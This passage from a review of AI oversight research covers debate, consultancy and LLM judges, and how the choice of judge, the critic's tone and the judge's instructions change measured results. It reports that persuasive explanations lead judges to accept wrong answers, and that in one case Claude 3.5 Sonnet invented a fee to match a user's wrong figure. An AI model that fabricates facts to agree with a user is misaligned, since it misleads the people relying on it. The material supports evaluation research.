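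Nobody opposed these explanations, so the experiment resembles open consultancy. A critic could make a judge stricter in the same way, reducing false acceptances without improving the judge's skill. Elasky and colleagues' programming results for Qwen3.5-35B suggest that their critic also improved the judge's skill. The d′ calculated from the error rates is about 1.4 after consultancy and 2.1 after debate.

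### When changing the judge reverses the result

Researchers sometimes use a model to judge whether criticism worked, and their findings can depend on which judge they choose. In *RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026), one model examined another's reasoning without knowing the right answer and objected if the steps didn't support the conclusion. The model being examined then revised its answer. To test the measurement, Chang and Geng had GPT-4o and the stronger GPT-5.2 judge the same responses to questions about cause and effect.

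With GPT-4o as judge, criticism seemed to help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which corrected 30 more answers than it spoiled. When GPT-5.2 judged the same responses, Claude had spoiled 11 more answers than it corrected, and the measured share of right answers it abandoned rose from 17.1% to 33.3%. Three of the five models tested looked worse under GPT-5.2, the stronger judge, and the other two kept the same classification. Chang and Geng conclude that weak judges give false assurance. The stronger judge is probably more accurate, but the disagreement alone doesn't prove which judge is right.

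The critic's tone had no consistent effect either. On mathematics problems where a user had suggested a wrong answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 95.4% before criticism, 94.4% after polite criticism and 98.0% after firm criticism. In one case, the polite critic mentioned the user's wrong figure, and Claude invented a fee to reach it. On the cause-and-effect questions, a firm tone made GPT-3.5 abandon right answers 14.8 percentage points more often, but did not make it correct more wrong ones.

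### Instructions and checks for judges

In tests by Cai and colleagues on ten judges reading persuasive explanations, two instructions helped the judges reject wrong answers. Telling the judge to decide conservatively increased its rejection rate by 25%, and telling it to answer the question itself first increased the rate by 13%. These increases are relative, so on a rejection rate of 30%, the conservative instruction would add only seven or eight points, which would not fully restore the rate seen without explanations. The effect also varied greatly, from a gain of 22.7 points for Gemma 3 12B to a loss of one point for InternVL3.5-8B, so a developer would need to test either instruction on the particular judge.

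There is less support for telling a judge to ignore persuasion. Hwang and colleagues tried this with one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, and it weakened some appeals but not others. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning tended to make the bias worse, because its explanations included the persuasive remarks. Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiments also found no benefit from step-by-step reasoning, so the advice to have judges "think first" needs care. Having the judge work out an answer independently seems more promising than having it write a justification after reading someone else's.

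The format of the exchange is easier to control. Kim and Khashabi recommend asking the model to evaluate the conflicting answers in a new session, instead of challenging it in the conversation where it gave its answer. That format had the best balance between corrections and mistakes, though only by a few points.

Human judges' confidence can help decide which verdicts to trust. In Carro and colleagues' pooled debate data, 61.3% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 increased accuracy to 75.0% but kept only 27.6% of the verdicts. Filtering by confidence would probably fail after consultancy, which raised confidence without improving accuracy. With several judges, the evidence supports collecting their votes before they talk to one another.

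Two further checks apply to the whole evaluation. The first compares the judge with a rule that accepts every answer from the actor. Neither group in the main experiment by Recchia and colleagues beat this rule. In the second, a stronger judge assesses a sample of the same exchanges, and both judges are compared with known answers. Without known answers, a result like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's in RAudit could mean that criticism did harm or that one of the judges was wrong.
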